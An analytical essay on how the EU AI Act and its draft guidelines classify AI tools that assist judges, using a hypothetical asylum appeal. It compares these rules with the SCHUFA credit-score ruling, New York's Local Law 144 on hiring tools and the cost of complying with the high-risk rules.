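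The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It does not appear to have adopted a final version yet. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt one by the end of 2026. However, the legal deadline is now August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

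The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for courts by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the four exemptions unchanged. Some courts may have longer, because the Act's transitional rule requires older systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030, according to the European Commission.

### The five subtasks under the draft

Three of the Commission's examples about courts are directly relevant to the appeal. One is a tool for judges who handle many similar claims. It extracts the relevant facts from each claim and groups similar cases, searches past decisions for patterns of reasoning, and suggests passages for the new decision. Extracting facts and grouping cases could be exempt as preparation if the tool did nothing else, but combined with the other two functions, they become part of a high-risk system.

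In another example, a tool reconstructs a timeline from the evidence and helps the judge search the file. The Commission places this tool outside the high-risk list altogether, because it organizes the material without analyzing it or drawing conclusions. Unlike the provider of an exempt system, its provider doesn't have to register it.

The third example is a tool that compares a judge's draft decision with the case file and identifies factual questions the draft does not address. It is exempt if it only checks for completeness and does not assess credibility, determine what happened or suggest how to answer the questions.

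The Commission doesn't discuss an appeal like the invented one, but its examples suggest how it might treat each subtask.

| Subtask | Likely treatment on its own | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Probably high-risk | Selecting key facts and arguments goes beyond retrieving documents |
| Chronology | Outside the list | Only if it arranges what the documents say and leaves conflicts open |
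| Flags | Unclear | The judge has not yet completed an assessment that they could improve |
| Draft questions | Unclear | The Commission's example covers only questions raised after the judge has drafted |
| Polished reasons | Exempt | Only if the tool is intended to leave the content unchanged |

How the Act treats the flags could depend on their wording. A label such as "serious credibility concern" is an evaluation of the appellant's reliability. That looks like profiling, which would rule out any exemption. The chronology has a similar problem. Placing the detention in May arguably resolves an ambiguity, which the Commission treats as a sign of interpretation.

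If one company sold all five functions as a single product, the whole product would probably be high-risk, including the function that polishes the reasons.

### Selection and framing

The Commission's distinction between retrieving material and selecting from it has some experimental support. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, quotations selected by the AI had a clear effect on people's judgments, while raw search results did not. In the visa example, the ban on hiding or ranking documents also addresses selection directly.

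The timeline example is less convincing. The doctor's letter in the appeal fits either date, so a tool that lists only dated events might leave it out. Every entry could be accurate, and the tool would draw no conclusions, but the judge would start with the conflicting dates and without the main evidence that could support the appellant. The experiments on AI summaries suggest that an accurate first account can still influence its reader.

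The example about repetitive claims also fits poorly with the one about visa files. A tool that extracts "relevant" facts must treat the rest as less relevant, much as a tool that labels documents "less useful" does. The two examples may be compatible if court staff use the extracted facts only to group similar claims, but if the judge reads those facts instead of the claim, the tool is in effect a summarizer.

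Framing is most likely to fall outside the rules when an AI edits the judge's text. The Commission would exempt software that improves the style of a judgment "without changing the content". Changing "unsure about dates" to "inconsistent on a material point" changes the content. But the exemption depends on what the provider intends the tool to do, so an editing tool could qualify even if it sometimes makes a judge's doubts sound stronger. The provider can't correct these changes unless it knows about them, and a test of grammar and readability wouldn't reveal them.

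The Commission has a stronger case for favoring tools that judges use after writing a draft. In the ICLR trial, AI feedback on finished reviews did not detectably change the acceptance rate. But a completeness check still selects what to raise. It could list four doubts about the appellant that the draft doesn't mention but omit the letter.

A check that works well can be hard to fit within the exemption for improvements. Suppose the tool flags that the judge never mentioned the doctor's letter, and she then reads it and allows the appeal. That is the most useful thing the tool could do for the appellant, but the Commission writes that a tool exempt as an improvement must not be intended to provide a materially different result. The argument that the judge changed the result and the tool only raised a question would apply equally to all five subtasks, including those the Commission wants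 to regulate.

These difficulties arise partly because the draft does not explain how to measure material influence. It names no reference process, so a provider cannot tell whether to compare its summarizer with a clerk, another AI system or no help. It also gives no threshold. In the invented log-odds example, the first subtask raised the chance of refusal from 40% to 47%, and all five raised it to 75%. The increase to 75% is surely material, but reasonable regulators could disagree about the increase to 47%. The Commission mostly infers influence from the type of task, which is quick and easy but can overestimate or underestimate it.

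### Tools from different vendors

It is doubtful whether the rule on split systems covers a judge who uses five unconnected tools from five companies. The Commission refers to systems that "form part of" a more complex system and to components configured for a high-risk use. Classification also depends on the *intended purpose*, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider of the chronology tool may not know that the judge also uses another company's summarizer, in which case no provider intended the combination.

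The Commission's test might still cover tools from different sellers, because it mentions "joint outputs" that materially influence a decision, and separately sold tools can produce these. The Commission also says that the rule should prevent companies from avoiding high-risk status through system design. But a judge who buys or opens tools separately isn't designing a system to avoid the law.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment |
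|---|---|
| One product with all five functions | Assessed as a whole |
| Five modules from one company, designed to work together | Assessed as a whole |
| Five companies' tools that the court links into one system | Assessed as a whole, with the court possibly responsible as provider |
| Five unconnected tools that a judge uses side by side | Probably assessed separately |

In the third arrangement, the court could take on a provider's duties. Under Article 25, this happens when an organization changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. A court may have made such a change if it feeds one vendor's chronology into another's question generator and uses the result to prepare hearings.

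The court would then need technical information from the vendors. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must supply documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious vendor could therefore include that prohibition in its terms and leave the court unable to test the combination properly. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 divides responsibility, which may address this problem.

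General-purpose chatbots face a stricter test. If a provider markets its system for a wide range of uses and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not change this if the company's examples or marketing encourage such uses. A judge who did all five subtasks with one chatbot could be using a high-risk system even though its maker never designed it for courts.

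The court is often the only organization that knows which tools its judges use together. The Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe the process in which they will use the system, so it could also cover the other tools. In the appeal, the summarizer would probably trigger the assessment. If the judge used only a timeline, a search tool and a style editor, the Act would not require an assessment, however much the three tools together influenced her.

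### When a score counts as the decision

A similar problem has arisen in EU data protection law with credit scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can seem to avoid the restriction by having a person sign off on each refusal.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on such a case, C-634/21, involving the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender information about her, and she asked the agency how it had worked out her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information, while its customers made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

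The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

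An asylum appellant could face the same gap, because the vendor of the summarizer decides nothing and the judge doesn't know why the software put the dates on the first page. The ruling also has an advantage over the AI Act, because its test depends on how much the decider relies on the output, whatever the provider intended.

However, the ruling would be hard to apply to the five subtasks. A credit score is a single verdict about a person, and a low one nearly always led to refusal, whereas a summary contains no verdict. The judge also might not draw strongly on any one of the five outputs, even if together they decide the appeal. Lawyers would have to persuade the Court to consider the outputs jointly, as the Commission proposes to do under the AI Act.

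Later developments have extended the ruling's consequences but have not settled this point. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about another credit assessment, the Court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier to automate decisions about contracts, but the proposal did not redefine "decision".

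The UK has since replaced its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. A caseworker who reads an AI summary, thinks about it and decides would probably count as meaningfully involved.

### Decisions with several stages

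Two years before SCHUFA, Binns and Veale asked where the decision occurs in a process with several stages. The ruling partly answers that question but leaves open other complications identified in their article.

A decision process can involve meaningful human judgment overall but none for some people. If software rejects 400 of 1,000 job applicants and a recruiter carefully considers the other 600, the 400 receive no human judgment. The same could happen in an asylum system if software sent some appeals to a full hearing and others to a quick review on paper.

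Another question is whether an automated step is significant because of how it could affect anyone or only because of how it actually affects a particular person. The first filter does no harm to an applicant who passes it and gets the job. If only harmful effects count, the same step is a restricted decision for some applicants and an ordinary one for others, and the employer can't know which until the process is over.

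Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can interpret Article 22 in a way that is clear, fair and consistent for many realistic processes. The AI Act avoids some of these problems by regulating a system before anyone uses it, but a regulator then has to predict the system's influence on decisions.

### New York's test for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to decide whether the software they use is influential enough to be regulated. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Employers who use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

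Under the city's rules, an output counts as substantial assistance only if an employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors. An employer could give 20% of the weight to an interview and 16% to each of five AI scores from different companies. The five scores would together carry 80% of the weight, but none would outweigh the interview. If each counts as a separate criterion, none requires an audit. A rule like the Commission's on split systems would be one way to address this combined influence.

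Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may have used no automated hiring tool and others may have concluded that theirs did not assist them substantially. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law.

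Enforcement did not resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The EU also begins with self-assessment but requires more record-keeping. A provider that claims an exemption must register the system, and authorities can fine providers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but the regulation adopted in 2026 kept it in a simpler form. The EU would still have New York's problem with tools that providers consider outside the list, such as the timeline, because those tools would not be in the database.

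### The case for narrow rules

Broad rules cost money, even for tools that do no harm. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. That comes to about €2 to €4 per appeal for a tool used in 10,000 appeals, but about €120 to €200 per appeal for one built for a small court with 200, which might be enough to stop the project.

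Assessing a combination as a whole isn't necessarily more expensive than assessing its parts. If each of the five subtasks were high-risk on its own, the same estimate would imply a total of €119,250 to €202,000, while a single product would incur the cost once. However, the estimate may not include the experiments with judges needed to measure combined influence.

Providers also face uncertainty about how to comply. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, more than 110 European businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because they lacked guidance and technical standards. Providers that follow official standards can presume that they comply with the law, but only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the version of the European Parliament's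 *AI Act* (2025) updated that month. A provider can know which tasks its own tool performs but not what else a judge will read that day, so a rule that made it answer for every combination would be hard to follow.

Any rule based on influence also has limits, because almost everything that reaches a judge can affect the outcome. The Commission leaves speech-to-text software outside the high-risk list, though it acknowledges that errors in a transcript may affect people's fundamental rights. It would reconsider if another AI system then summarized the transcript or selected the key arguments. This seems a reasonable place to draw the line, but it means that no high-risk safeguards apply at the point where software mishears an unfamiliar accent, the kind of error Sargeant described.

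The strongest reason for caution is that some of the most influential tools improve decisions. The assistant that Worledge and colleagues tested on debt cases in Los Angeles made reviewers more accurate, but it gave a verdict on each legal requirement, so a court in the EU would probably have to treat it as high-risk. If the rules delayed such a tool by a year, people would keep losing cases that the court should have rejected. High-risk status does not forbid the tool, and the required testing could show that its influence is beneficial. Whether the rules do more good than harm depends partly on whether a court can afford to comply and how many errors its judges make while they wait for the tool.
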